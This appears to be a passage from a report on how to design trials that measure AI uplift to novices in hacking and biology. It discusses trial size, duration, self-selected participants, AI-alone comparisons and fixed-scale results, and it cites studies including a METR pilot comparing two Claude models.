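AI may perform much worse at ordinary work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the method, since Naam estimated the benchmark horizons indirectly and real work can include requests that nobody could fulfil. The gap is still a reason not to assume that an agent with a one-day benchmark horizon could run a day-long criminal operation.

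Hacking is more like METR's tasks than laboratory work is, because much of it is software work and an agent can often check whether it has gained access. The agent that solved all of RAND's practice challenges in April 2026 shows how quickly a trial of assisted novices can become a test of the AI itself. In biology, people still have to do the laboratory work by hand, so human skill is likely to matter for longer.

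### What better trials would look like

These arguments favour trials that include several levels of skill, last longer, study people who choose to do something difficult, test the AI alone and report results on a fixed scale. Each of these features has drawbacks, and the case for each rests on the reasoning above because nobody has compared competing designs directly.

Testing complete novices, people with some training and specialists separately would show whether AI narrows or widens the gap between them. The main drawback is that the trial must be larger. Detecting a difference between two groups' gains takes about four times as many people as detecting the average gain, if the difference is as large as that average. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students. Splitting the experts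 and the students into people with and without AI leaves about 25 people in each of the four groups, enough to detect only a very large difference between the experts' and students' gains.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. It recommends describing how AI changes people's behaviour instead of seeking statistical power, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A small trial can do this well, and the descriptions are useful for finding out where people get stuck. But developers also use trials to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, which requires an estimate of how much the model helps, with a margin of error.

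Longer trials give people time to learn how to use the AI and to recover from mistakes. They also show whether the AI lets people do new things or only speeds up what they could have done anyway. But Hong and colleagues' trial offered each of its 153 participants 156 hours in the laboratory, almost 24,000 hours in total, and new models came out before it ended. Researchers can record progress throughout a long trial, as Zhang and colleagues did by asking for participants' best answers at regular intervals. Early results would be available while the models were still current.

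A self-selected group would better resemble the people of concern, who choose their goal and pursue it without supervision. Riedl and Bogert point out that experiments which impose AI on people can measure its effect, but not what happens when people decide for themselves whether to use it. Researchers could recruit volunteers for a demanding, harmless project and then randomly decide which of them get AI, so that enthusiasm would not be confused with the effect of the AI. Prizes for success would also help, since most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues received hourly pay with no reward for doing well.

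Even so, such a trial would study keen volunteers rather than criminals, because no ethical trial can recruit people who intend harm. It could also leave highly motivated people with lasting skills, so the project they work on must be safe in anyone's hands.

An AI-alone comparison shows whether people improve the model's results or make them worse. It is easy to run for tasks on a computer, and researchers can repeat it whenever a new model appears. The result is not an upper limit on performance, because a person and a model together sometimes outperform either alone, and a poorly configured agent can make a model look weaker than it is. In a laboratory, there is no true AI-alone group unless robots do the work. The nearest substitute is a skilled technician who follows the model's instructions exactly, which tests the quality of the instructions but not whether a novice could carry them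 out.

Results on a fixed scale would include the number of people who finish, the time and money they spend, and the step at which the others stop. A ratio alone is not enough, because a rise from 1% to 4% and one from 20% to 80% are both fourfold but call for different decisions. Keeping the task the same also lets researchers compare models from year to year. But a fixed task can leak into training data or become too easy, and a practice network frozen in 2026 will not resemble the defences of 2028. A second version with active defenders would help, but it would cost more and its results would be harder to compare over time.

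METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measured the newer model's uplift over the older one, not the total uplift from AI. Comparing models may become more practical than comparing people with and without AI, as people who are used to AI grow less willing to work without it.

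Few organisations could afford all of these, and the best use of money differs between the two fields. In cybersecurity, frequent tests of agents working alone on fixed and defended systems would reveal more than another long trial of novices with chatbots. In biology, tests of the AI alone can detect improvements in its advice, but only laboratory trials with novices can show whether they can act on it.
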